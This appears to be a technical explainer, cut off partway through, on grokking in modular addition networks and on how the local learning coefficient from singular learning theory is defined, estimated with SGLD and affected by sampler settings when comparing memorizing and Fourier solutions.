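# Learning coefficients of memorizing and algorithmic solutions in grokking tasks

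## Two ways to solve modular addition, and what the local learning coefficient measures

In grokking, a neural network reaches full accuracy on its training examples early but starts to get other examples right only much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many training steps. Researchers study the effect mostly on small arithmetic puzzles, especially addition modulo a fixed number, because they know every possible question and answer and can often work out how a trained network gets its results. Two very different settings of the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) fit the training examples of such a puzzle, one that amounts to a lookup table and one that implements a real method for adding.

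The two solutions can be compared using the local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ), a number from singular learning theory. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of Bayesian statistics for models whose parameters are partly redundant. The LLC measures how quickly the volume of weights around a solution that perform nearly as well shrinks as the allowed increase in error is reduced. A low λ marks a degenerate solution, one whose weights can change in many directions with little or no effect on the network's error. Since 2023 several groups have estimated or derived λ for networks that grok. The results have prompted an appealing explanation, that training ends at the adding method because it is more degenerate and therefore simpler. Whether this explanation holds depends on details of the task and of the coefficient.

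### The task and the delay

The modular addition task is to predict (a + b) mod p, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. On a clock face with p hours, numbered from 0, the answer is the hour the hand reaches if it starts at a and moves forward b hours. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 6 is 9, and 9 mod 7 is 2. The experimenter randomly picks some of the p² possible pairs (a, b) for training and keeps the rest for testing. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. This input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3, so the network has to learn how the numbers are related from the answers.

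In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) were the first to report the delay. They trained a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models), with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to fill in missing entries in tables of operations on abstract symbols. Their best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on half of the table. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The loss on those unseen pairs (a measure of error that also counts how confident the wrong answers are) rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell.

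The operations included addition, subtraction, several polynomials and the composition of permutations. The long delay between memorizing and generalizing was typical only when the training set was close to the smallest size from which a network could generalize. With more data, training and validation accuracy rose more or less together. On some operations the networks never generalized. For example, on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 they only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

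The standard run for modular addition comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They set p = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 out of 12,769. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then climbed to nearly 100%.

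Their training included weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, and their networks did not grok without that or some other regularization. But grokking does not always require regularization. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, and Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, produced grokking using plain gradient descent with no regularization. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Weight decay still helps a great deal. Power and colleagues found that networks needed less than half as much data with it as with most other interventions.

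A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents grokking as a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit that differ in efficiency under weight decay. Efficiency here depends on the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. The LLC instead measures how freely the weights can move, whatever their size.

### A lookup table in weights

Both solutions are easiest to see in the network that Gromov used, which has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible a and one for every possible b. Given an input (a, b), the unit adds its weights for a and b and squares the sum. The network has p outputs, one for each candidate answer c, and each output is a weighted sum of those squares. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest output. With N hidden units, the network has 3Np weights.

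Two hidden units can store the single fact that 3 + 6 gives 2. The first has weight 1 for a = 3 and weight 1 for b = 6. The second has weight 1 for a = 3 and weight −1 for b = 6. Their other input weights are zero. On the input (3, 6), the squares of their weighted sums are 4 and 0. The squares are 1 and 1 on an input with a = 3 or b = 6 but not both, and 0 and 0 on any other input. Output c = 2 adds the first square and subtracts the second, which gives 4 on (3, 6) and 0 on every other pair. Two more units store each additional training pair. The finished network fits all its training pairs and returns zero for every candidate on every unseen pair.

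The notation in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same point more generally. If x is the concatenation of the two one-hot vectors, each output of a squared-activation network has the form xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix built from the weights. Every pair (a, b) has its own entry in Q. With enough hidden units, these entries can be set independently, so the network can represent any table of answers, including a random one.

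No trained network stores its pairs this neatly. Two units for each of 3,830 pairs would take 7,660 units, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues memorized its training set with 512, so the stored pairs must share units somehow. Nanda and colleagues recognize memorization by the network's behaviour, which is correct on the training pairs and incorrect on the rest. They don't identify a mechanism for it in the weights, so "memorizing solution" is a less precise label than "algorithmic solution".

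There are p^(p²) ways to fill a p × p table with numbers from 0 to p − 1, or about 2.6 × 10⁴¹ for p = 7. Gromov observes that grokking is impossible on the overwhelming majority of these tables because their entries follow no rule. A network can only memorize such tables. The addition table is one of the rare ones that follow a rule.

### The Fourier solution, step by step

Weights that compute modular addition use the clock picture. They place each hour a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is a whole number. Adding hours then becomes adding angles, and a full turn brings the hand back to where it was, which is what "mod p" means.

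Write A = 2πka/p, B = 2πkb/p and C = 2πkc/p. A hidden unit whose weights for a are the values cos A, and whose weights for b are the values cos B, adds up cos A + cos B. Squaring produces the product of the two cosines, and with it a term in the sum of the angles:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

When p = 7, a = 3, b = 6 and k = 1, the cosines are about −0.901 and 0.623, their sum is −0.278, and its square is 0.077. The five terms on the right-hand side are 1, 0.312, −0.111, −0.223 and −0.901, which also add up to 0.077. Only the fourth term, −0.223, is useful. It is cos(2π · 9/7), which equals cos(2π · 2/7), so it depends on the inputs only through the answer, 2.

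The output weights turn the useful term into a score. If the unit's weight to output c is cos C, its contribution includes cos(A + B) · cos C, and that equals ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C). The piece to keep is cos(A + B − C), or written out

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

because it reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer. In the example the seven candidates score as follows.

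| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(2π(9 − c)/7) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Gromov's closed-form weights suppress the unwanted terms by shifting each cosine by its own phase. The weights of a hidden unit become cos(A + φ₁) for a, cos(B + φ₂) for b and cos(C + φ₃) for output c, so every term in the expansion contains some combination of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. Gromov draws the phases at random, subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The phases then cancel in the term with A + B − C, so that term is the same in every unit of a given frequency and adds up across units. All other terms keep a random phase and average out to almost nothing over many units. The formula is therefore approximate, and it gets more accurate as the hidden layer gets wider.

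One can also choose the phases by hand. The difference (cos A + cos B)² − (cos A − cos B)² equals 4 cos A cos B, by the same identity that the lookup table above uses to store a pair. Four units of this kind combine to give cos(A + B) with no leftover terms, four more give sin(A + B), and all eight obey Gromov's rule for the phases. Both solutions therefore use pairs of squares to multiply two quantities. The table uses one pair for each entry, while the Fourier solution uses a few pairs for each frequency, which serves all p² entries.

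A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the margin over the next-best candidates is small, at 0.38 for p = 7 and about 0.0015 for p = 113. Summing over several frequencies widens the margin because the next-best candidates differ from one frequency to another. With k = 1, 2 and 3 together, the right answer in the p = 7 example scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5. Gromov's formula uses all the frequencies, and their sum is a single spike at the right answer. A squared-error loss requires this spike when the target is 1 at the right answer and 0 elsewhere.

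### How researchers found it in trained networks

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer had learned this solution in training, without anyone designing it in. The transformer has a different architecture from Gromov's network but uses the same trigonometry. The researchers took the matrix that turns each input number into a vector and decomposed it into waves. Nearly all its weight was on six frequencies, and the later layers mainly used five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix from the hidden units to the outputs was close to rank 10, with one cosine direction and one sine direction for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple polynomial in sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the unit's variance.

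Resemblance of this sort can mislead, so the researchers also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the hidden activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies and doesn't need the rest.

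The researchers knew which five frequencies the solution uses, so they could track its growth during training. In the first 1,400 epochs the network memorized the training data, and the five frequencies played no part. From then until about epoch 9,400, the training and test losses both stayed flat while the Fourier circuit formed. The test loss fell sharply only in the last phase, which ended around epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorizing solution. The weights therefore held a mixture of the two solutions for thousands of epochs, which makes it harder to attribute the LLC of a checkpoint from the middle of training to either the memorizing or the general solution.

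Gromov instead started with the formula and checked whether training finds it. Training on 49% of the pairs for p = 97 with plain gradient descent produced periodic weights, and the combination φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, as his rule requires. The match was close but not exact. Some noise remained in the weights at the end of training, and trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula with its random phases, presumably because the optimizer tunes the phases to cancel better. Networks wider than (p − 1)/2 units contained several copies of the same frequency with different phases, and the LLC responds to this redundancy.

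It is less settled how uniform the solution is across architectures. Some researchers have interpreted differences between individual units as signs of distinct algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* presents them as variants of one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The solutions are similar enough to group together for a comparison with memorization. Below, "Fourier solution" means weights that compute the sum with sines and cosines of a few frequencies and so get the unseen pairs right.

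### The coefficient as a volume exponent

The definition of the LLC goes back to Watanabe's work on whole models. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to a single solution. Let L(w) be the loss at weights w, and let w* be a local minimum. Allow a little extra loss ε, and collect all the weights in a small ball around w* whose loss is below L(w*) + ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε goes to zero the volume shrinks according to a law of the form

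V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The multiplicity m, a whole number, adds a logarithmic correction that disappears when m = 1. The constant c does not affect λ.

Lau and colleagues also interpret the law in terms of bits. Specifying the low-loss set inside the ball takes −log₂(f) bits, where f is the fraction of the ball that the set fills. When m = 1, halving an already small ε multiplies the set's volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying it takes λ more bits. For a solution with λ = 50, each halving of the permitted error requires 50 more bits of precision in the weights.

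Four small losses show how this works. Let each parameter range from −1 to 1, with the minimum at zero.

For L = w₁² + w₂² the low-loss set is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

Now suppose L = w₁² in the same two-parameter space, so that w₂ has no effect. The set is a strip of width 2√ε that runs the length of the square. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = 1/2, which is lower by 1/2 because one parameter has no effect.

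With L = w₁²w₂², the loss is zero on both axes, and the low-loss set is a cross whose arms widen towards the middle. Its area is 4√ε + 2√ε · (−log ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so λ is again 1/2, but m = 2. The low-loss area is larger than for a single zero line by a logarithmic factor, but the exponent is the same.

The last example is L = w⁴ in one parameter. The set where L < ε is the interval |w| < ε^(1/4), which has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The loss rises very slowly near w = 0, which also lowers λ even though no direction is perfectly flat.

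| Loss | λ | m | Share of the range with loss below 10⁻⁴ | Share with loss below 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.000000008 |
| w₁², two parameters | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0010 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The last three cases follow a rule. When the loss is a product of even powers of the parameters, with parameter j raised to the power 2kⱼ, λ is the smallest of the values 1/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of parameters that tie for it. Watanabe's theory shows that a suitable change of coordinates brings any loss in the class he considers into such a form locally, while introducing a factor for how the coordinates stretch volume. This is also why λ is always rational. The coordinate change is usually very hard to find for a neural network, so researchers mostly estimate λ by sampling weights near the solution with noisy gradient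 steps.

A minimum can have a low λ and still be sharply curved. Replacing w₁² with 100w₁² makes the valley ten times narrower at every ε, but λ stays at 1/2 because only the constant c changes. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss values. Common measures of curvature can change, so rewriting the same network in different coordinates can make its minimum look sharper or flatter.

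Statisticians call a model regular if it has no redundancy, so that distinct parameters always give distinct predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction from a minimum. All d parameters of a regular model behave like those of the first toy loss, so λ = d/2 at every minimum and cannot be used to distinguish solutions. Neural networks are not regular but singular. In Gromov's network, for example, doubling all the incoming weights of a hidden unit and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves every output unchanged. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. This redundancy lowers λ below d/2 by an amount that can differ between solutions, so λ can be used to rank the lookup table and the Fourier solution even though both have the same number of parameters.

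### Why λ appears in Bayesian scores

Volume matters to Bayesian inference because a posterior distribution weighs whole regions of parameters, and a good fit at one isolated point counts for little. Given n examples, the score of a region around w* is its free energy, the negative logarithm of the total weight that the posterior puts there before normalization. To leading order it is

F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ · log n

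with lower values preferred. (The multiplicity contributes a further −(m − 1) log log n.) The first term charges for misfit and the second for complexity. Take two regions that fit equally well, with coefficients 10 apart, and n = 3,830. The gap in free energy is 10 × 8.25, or about 82, and the posterior favours the more degenerate region by roughly 10³⁶ to 1, if one ignores the constant terms that the formula leaves out. The region with the higher coefficient would need an average loss lower by about 0.02 to draw level. Since one term grows with n and the other only with log n, the preferred region can change as the data grow.

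In Watanabe's theory, the same number also determines prediction error. If the model can represent the true distribution, the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new examples, beyond the unavoidable error, is about λ/n, which is d/(2n) for a regular model. A singular model with a million weights can therefore predict far better than its size suggests.

These theorems are about Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. Lau and colleagues say that the role of λ in deciding which solutions a model favours has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, though they suspect that it extends to stochastic gradient descent. Cullen and colleagues likewise distinguish which region the posterior prefers from when, or whether, training moves there.

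### Which loss?

For a memorizing solution, we need to specify which loss L is. The training loss is the average error over the training pairs. The population loss is the average error over all possible examples, which for modular addition means all p² pairs. Lau and colleagues define the LLC at a local minimum of the population loss.

The Fourier solution, at least in its idealized form, is a minimum of the population loss because it gets every pair right. A memorizing solution is wrong on most of the unseen pairs, and some small change in the weights would reduce the population loss, so it is not a minimum. About half of any tiny ball around it has a lower loss than the centre, so V(ε) approaches a positive value instead of zero as ε shrinks. The volume law therefore fails and gives no exponent to measure. Strictly speaking, this means the LLC of a memorizing solution is undefined for the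 population loss.

On the training loss the comparison makes sense. A lookup table for the training pairs and a Fourier solution both bring that loss to nearly zero, so they are two low points of one and the same function, and one can ask how the volume shrinks around each. Cullen and colleagues set up the problem in this way, with a fixed training set and several competing near-zero basins. ("Nearly" matters for some losses. A squared error can reach exactly zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, only approaches zero as the outputs grow without limit, so a trained network never quite arrives at a minimum, and the definition fits it only approximately.)

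Switching to the training loss makes λ depend on which pairs are in the training set. If a pair is left out, the loss no longer penalizes getting it wrong, which can enlarge the low-loss set but never shrink it. So the Fourier solution's coefficient is no higher on the training loss than on the population loss, and may be lower. Two values of λ are comparable only if they come from the same training pairs.

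Fixing the data also changes the meaning of n in the free-energy formula. It now sets how heavily the score penalizes extra loss, rather than counting new examples as they arrive.

The most serious drawback is that the λ/n result about generalization, which applies to true solutions and the population loss, does not carry over to the training loss. The volume around a low point of the training loss does not depend on the unseen pairs. No general theorem of singular learning theory implies that the Fourier solution has the lower λ on the training loss. If it does, that is a fact about modular addition and these networks, and someone has to measure or derive it.

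The appealing story raises two questions. The first is whether the Fourier solution is more degenerate than a memorizing solution of the same training set, in the same network and on the same loss. Experiments and formulas can answer this, within the limits of their methods. The second is whether the Fourier solution, if it is more degenerate, is therefore the simpler algorithm, meaning the one with the shorter description. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) assumed this link in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, one of the earliest attempts to measure the coefficient, when they introduced it as a measure of "information complexity (read: program length)". However, the bits in the volume law measure how precisely one must set the weights of one particular network, and a connection between that precision and program length would have to be demonstrated.

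## How the coefficient is estimated from a trained network

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights that cluster near the solution and recording how far the loss rises on average. In theory, that average rise is enough to recover λ. They cannot measure V(ε) directly in a network with thousands of weights, because the low-loss set fills so small a share of any ball around the solution that random points would almost never land in it.

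### From the free energy to an average loss

The free energy is the negative logarithm of an integral over a region of weights. To get an estimator, multiply the loss in that integral by a factor β, the inverse temperature:

Z(β) = ∫ exp(−nβ L(w)) dw

The integral runs over a small neighbourhood of the solution w*, and β = 1 gives back the free energy, F = −log Z(1), if one leaves out the prior. Weights whose loss exceeds L(w*) by much more than 1/(nβ) contribute almost nothing. Up to a constant factor, Z(β) is therefore exp(−nβ L(w*)) times the volume V(ε) at ε = 1/(nβ). When m = 1, the volume law turns this into

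log Z(β) ≈ −nβ L(w*) − λ log(nβ) + constant

Now differentiate with respect to β. The left-hand side becomes −n⟨L⟩, where ⟨L⟩ is the average loss of weights drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβ L(w)). The right-hand side becomes −n L(w*) − λ/β. Rearranging gives the estimator, written λ̂:

λ̂ = nβ (⟨L⟩ − L(w*))

Cullen and colleagues derive the formula this way. Lau and colleagues start from a result by Watanabe, which is also why they set β = 1/log n. At that temperature, n⟨L⟩ is n L(w*) + λ log n, which equals the free energy to leading order.

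We can check the estimator on the toy losses from the definition of the LLC. For L = w², the sampled weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), so the average loss ⟨L⟩ is 1/(2nβ) and λ̂ = 1/2. For L = w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4nβ) and λ̂ = 1/4. Both estimates equal the true coefficients at any temperature.

The estimate is less accurate for the cross-shaped valley L = w₁²w₂² because its multiplicity m is 2. The logarithmic factor in the volume law lowers the estimate by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ), which shrinks very slowly as the dataset grows. With n = 3,830, the usual training set size for modular addition, a perfect sampler would return about 0.38 instead of 0.5. Cullen and colleagues suggest removing this bias by estimating at several temperatures and extrapolating.

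### The sampling procedure

Averaging over exp(−nβ L(w)) exactly is intractable for a neural network, so Lau and colleagues approximate the average using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD resembles ordinary training with random noise added at each step, so the weights move around a low-loss region without settling. To keep them near the solution w*, the sampler adds a spring-like penalty, (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖², where γ is the localization strength.

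1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss L(w*) on the training set.
2. Draw a random batch of training examples and compute the gradient ∇L of the loss on that batch.
3. Change the weights by −(ε/2)·[nβ ∇L + γ(w − w*)] and add normal noise of variance ε to every weight. (Here ε is the step size, not the loss tolerance in the volume law.)
4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps, recording the batch loss at each one.
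5. Discard the early part of the run, called burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing from L(w*) to its typical sampled level.
6. Average the remaining losses, apply the formula, and average the result over several independent runs, or chains.

Suppose a network has a loss of 0.002 on 3,830 training pairs. Then log n is 8.25, β is 0.121 and nβ is 464. Four chains have average losses of 0.240, 0.236, 0.244 and 0.232 after burn-in. Their mean, 0.238, is 0.236 above the trained network's loss, so λ̂ = 464 × 0.236, or about 110. A regular model with 220 parameters would have the same coefficient, however many weights the network has. Individually, the four chains give values between about 107 and 112. This spread indicates the random error of sampling, but not any error the chains share because they use the same γ and step size.

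Batch gradients and a finite step size reduce the computation SGLD needs, but they remove the guarantee that it samples from the right distribution. The sampler also uses a penalty, with strength γ, that discourages distant weights without excluding them, whereas the definition of the LLC excludes all weights outside a ball. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two lead to the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions to future work.

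### Tests against known values

Researchers test estimates of the learning coefficient mainly on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear step in between. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss surface is highly degenerate because many combinations of matrices have the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks, which lets researchers compare their estimates with the true values.

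Lau and colleagues generated deep linear networks in six size classes, drawing the weights at random and reducing the rank of about half the matrices. They created training data from each network's own outputs, so its weights were an exact minimum of the loss.

| Parameters, order of magnitude | Layers | Widths | Step size | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
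| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

Lau and colleagues set γ to 1 and used only the last 10% of each run. The estimates follow the theoretical values closely in all six classes, and also when ordinary training finds the minimum, which is closer to how researchers use the method. They plot the relative error of each network but give no average or maximum, so the overall error is hard to state as a percentage. Some chains diverged, and those experiments failed.

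Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all global minima, while the experiment measured the LLC at one randomly chosen minimum. Lau and colleagues expected little difference between the two but couldn't be certain. *From Global to Local* (2025) later computed the LLC at generic minima, though only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

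The evidence is weaker for networks with nonlinear units. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full training set and corrects its own numerical errors, on a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The estimates agreed for training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that using minibatches does no harm in a network of that size, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are close to the true λ, which was unknown for that network. Furman and Lau (2024) acknowledge in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that success on deep linear networks doesn't establish accuracy on nonlinear ones, and that testing this would need new mathematics. This limitation applies to every network that groks modular addition in the studies covered here, because they are all nonlinear.

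Known values also help researchers choose settings. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used the known coefficients of deep linear networks in a preliminary sweep, to narrow the range of sampler settings worth trying. Without a known answer, one has to rely on indirect signs. Too small a step or too short a run gives an underestimate, because the loss hasn't finished rising. Too large a step gives an overestimate or makes the chain diverge. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, a loss curve that has become truly flat, and a step size at which the error-correcting sampler would accept 90 to 95% of the moves. (They advise a larger step when acceptance falls below that range. This is presumably a slip, since larger steps cause the errors.)

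### One model, many estimates

Cullen and colleagues changed only γ and the SGLD step size for a single trained model, and the estimates differed by orders of magnitude. For each step size, they found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate, which they attribute to the larger volume of weight space that the sampler can reach as γ decreases. They conclude that exact comparisons between theoretical and estimated values are difficult, and that estimates should be compared only when the settings are the same.

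The experiment covers only one model, but that is enough to show that an estimated LLC has little meaning as an absolute number. If the procedure were recovering λ, the estimate should hardly change over some range of γ, where γ is large enough to hold the sampler in place but too small to distort the result. Cullen and colleagues report no such plateau, so their experiment gives no basis for treating any one value of γ as correct.

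A single direction in weight space is enough to see where the dependence on γ comes from. Let the loss in that direction be a·w², where a is the curvature. With the spring included, the sampled w has variance 1/(2nβa + γ), and the direction contributes

½ · 1/(1 + γ/(2nβa))

to the estimate. If the curvature is far above γ/(2nβ), the direction counts for the full ½ that it should. If the curvature is far below that threshold, the direction counts for almost nothing, and the sampler treats it as flat even though it isn't. In a network whose curvatures span many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in γ removes another batch of directions from the count.

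Step size and run length have a similar effect. The sampler needs roughly 1/(εnβa) steps to spread out fully in a direction of curvature a, so a short run with small steps also misses directions of low curvature. In many runs, the small steps and short run length keep the sampler local more than the spring does. At the settings for the largest deep linear networks, the spring alone would take about 100 million steps to act, and the runs lasted 50,000.

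*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports an extreme case in large models. Over 160 updates of a model component, noise alone would move each weight by about 0.063, and the spring would cancel only about 0.002% of that movement. A reader who saw only that γ was above zero might wrongly assume that the spring was keeping the samples close.

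Settings sometimes differ even within a paper. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 for its five experiments, so the sizes of its estimates can't be compared across experiments.

### When the trained weights are not a minimum

The derivation assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss that the sampler uses. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise treats the estimate as a true LLC only near a local minimum. Networks trained on modular addition can violate this condition in several ways.

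Cross-entropy loss can make the estimate unreliable, because it keeps falling as the outputs grow and never reaches a minimum. For example, suppose a model has one parameter w, equal to the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the only alternative on every example, so that L = log(1 + e^(−w)). If training stops at w = 5, where the loss is 0.0067, and the estimator uses nβ = 464 and γ = 1, the sampler drifts towards larger w and lower loss, and λ̂ is about −1.9. With γ = 100, it is about −0.08. A true LLC can't be negative, and this model doesn't have one because its loss has no minimum.

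Large networks don't usually give such obviously impossible values, because random noise in thousands of other directions raises the loss by more than the drift lowers it. In experiments on image classifiers trained with cross-entropy, Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand and describe them as rare. But downhill drift can still make a positive estimate too low.

Weight decay creates a finite minimum, but of the loss plus the decay term rather than of the loss alone. At the end of training, the gradient of the loss, which favors larger weights, balances the gradient of the decay term, which favors smaller ones. If the sampler then uses the loss without the decay term, as Lau and colleagues did in their experiments with this kind of regularization, the gradient at the trained weights is no longer zero. Including the decay term fixes this but adds curvature in directions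 that would otherwise be flat. For the loss w₁² in two parameters, for example, it raises λ from 1/2 to 1, which removes the degeneracy that λ was meant to measure.

The same problem is worse at a checkpoint from the middle of training, because the optimizer is still moving downhill there. The estimate then depends on the slope of the loss around the checkpoint as well as the volume of the surrounding region. Lau and colleagues list starting away from a minimum as a cause of negative estimates. A smaller step, a shorter run or a larger γ can remove the negative values, but the first two risk too little exploration and the third can obscure the shape of the loss. The estimated LLC therefore tracks λ during training only where the training loss has nearly stopped falling. Elsewhere it measures how the loss responds to noise, which may still be informative, but the theorems about λ don't apply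 to it.

Furman and Lau avoided this problem in an experiment on deep linear networks by replacing the training labels at each checkpoint with the network's own outputs. This made the loss zero, so each checkpoint was a global minimum. The estimate rose whenever the network began to use a matrix of higher rank. Using predicted probabilities as labels would similarly give cross-entropy a finite minimum. However, the estimate would then measure how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the network's present behaviour, including its mistakes, rather than to fit the true answers.

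### Fixed settings and the scale of the weights

Keeping γ and the step size fixed, as Cullen and colleagues advise, removes one source of error but isn't enough when the two solutions have weights of different sizes. The true λ doesn't depend on the units used to measure the weights, but both settings do, because γ sets the penalty on distance in weight space and the step size sets how far the noise moves each weight.

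Rewriting a model with loss w² in terms of the parameter u = 10w changes the loss to u²/100, but the model is the same and λ is still 1/2. The estimates below use nβ = 464 and a sampler that has fully spread out.

| γ | Estimate using w | Estimate using u = 10w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.241 |
| 100 | 0.451 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.241 | 0.005 |

At γ = 100, the same model seems about ten times as degenerate in one set of units as in the other. Stretching the weights by a factor s has exactly the same effect as multiplying γ by s² and dividing the step size by s². Using the same γ and step size for models whose weights differ in scale is therefore equivalent to comparing them at different settings, which Cullen and colleagues warn against.

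In a real network, larger weights don't always mean a lower estimate. Doubling the incoming weights of Gromov's network and dividing the outgoing weights by four leaves its outputs unchanged, but divides the curvature in the incoming directions by 4 and multiplies the curvature in the outgoing direction by 16. Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on which directions lie near the threshold, so the total weight norm doesn't determine the sign of the error. Memorizing and Fourier solutions also differ by more than a rescaling, so a difference in their estimates may partly or wholly reflect a real difference in their learning coefficients.

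Lau and colleagues tested a related case. They rescaled two neighbouring layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, without changing what the network computes, and the estimate stayed the same. But they had to set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, because plain SGLD would have needed prohibitively small steps. In practice nobody knows the right factors in advance. Samplers that adapt each weight's step size automatically, as the Adam and RMSProp optimizers do, are a partial remedy, and *From Global to Local* found that they estimate the LLC of deep linear networks better than plain SGLD. But adapting the steps, if done correctly, only changes how fast the sampler explores, and the spring still penalizes raw distance.

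*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the radius within which the sampler stays as "a scale index", a choice of the scale at which to examine the loss. On this view, two networks examined at the same radius are examined at different relative scales if their weights differ in size. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* divided the distance the sampler travels by the typical size of a weight, which gives a measure of this relative scale. The median ratio was 4.76 under the documented settings and 0.078 with a very strong spring.

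The s² rule also suggests a check for grokking experiments, where weight decay changes the size of the weights as the network moves from one solution to the other. If one solution's weights are about three times as large as the other's, its coefficient should also be estimated with γ nine times smaller and the step size nine times larger. If this change reverses the ranking of the two solutions, the ranking reflects the sampler's settings and is not evidence of which solution is more degenerate. If the ranking holds over a wide range of both settings, the difference in weight scale is much less likely to explain it.

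## Networks trained on modular addition and on random tables

The first estimates for both kinds of solution came from a weekend hackathon on singular learning theory and AI alignment, held in Melbourne in October 2023. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob published the results as a blog post, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, and shared their code, but the work was not peer reviewed. They trained one set of networks on modular addition and another set, of the same design, on tables of random answers, which can only be memorized. The estimates grew in proportion to p for addition and roughly in proportion to p² for the random tables.

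### The networks and the sampler

Each network receives a and b as one-hot vectors and shortens both with the same embedding matrix. Two separate linear maps, one for a and one for b, carry the shortened vectors to the hidden layer, where the network adds them unit by unit. Each hidden unit then applies GELU, a smooth curved function common in language models, and a final linear map turns the hidden units into p scores, one for each candidate answer. With an embedding of length e and h hidden units, such a network has

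ep + 2eh + hp

weights, leaving aside any biases. GELU is not a square, but close to zero it is approximately x/2 + 0.4x². A hidden unit that adds two cosines therefore still produces their product, which is what the Fourier solution needs.

Panickssery and Vaintrob say their networks have between about 500 and 8,000 neurons. They probably mean weights, since they also mention a handwritten-digit classifier with "over a million neurons". They used five primes, from 23 to 53, and averaged five independent training and sampling runs for each prime.

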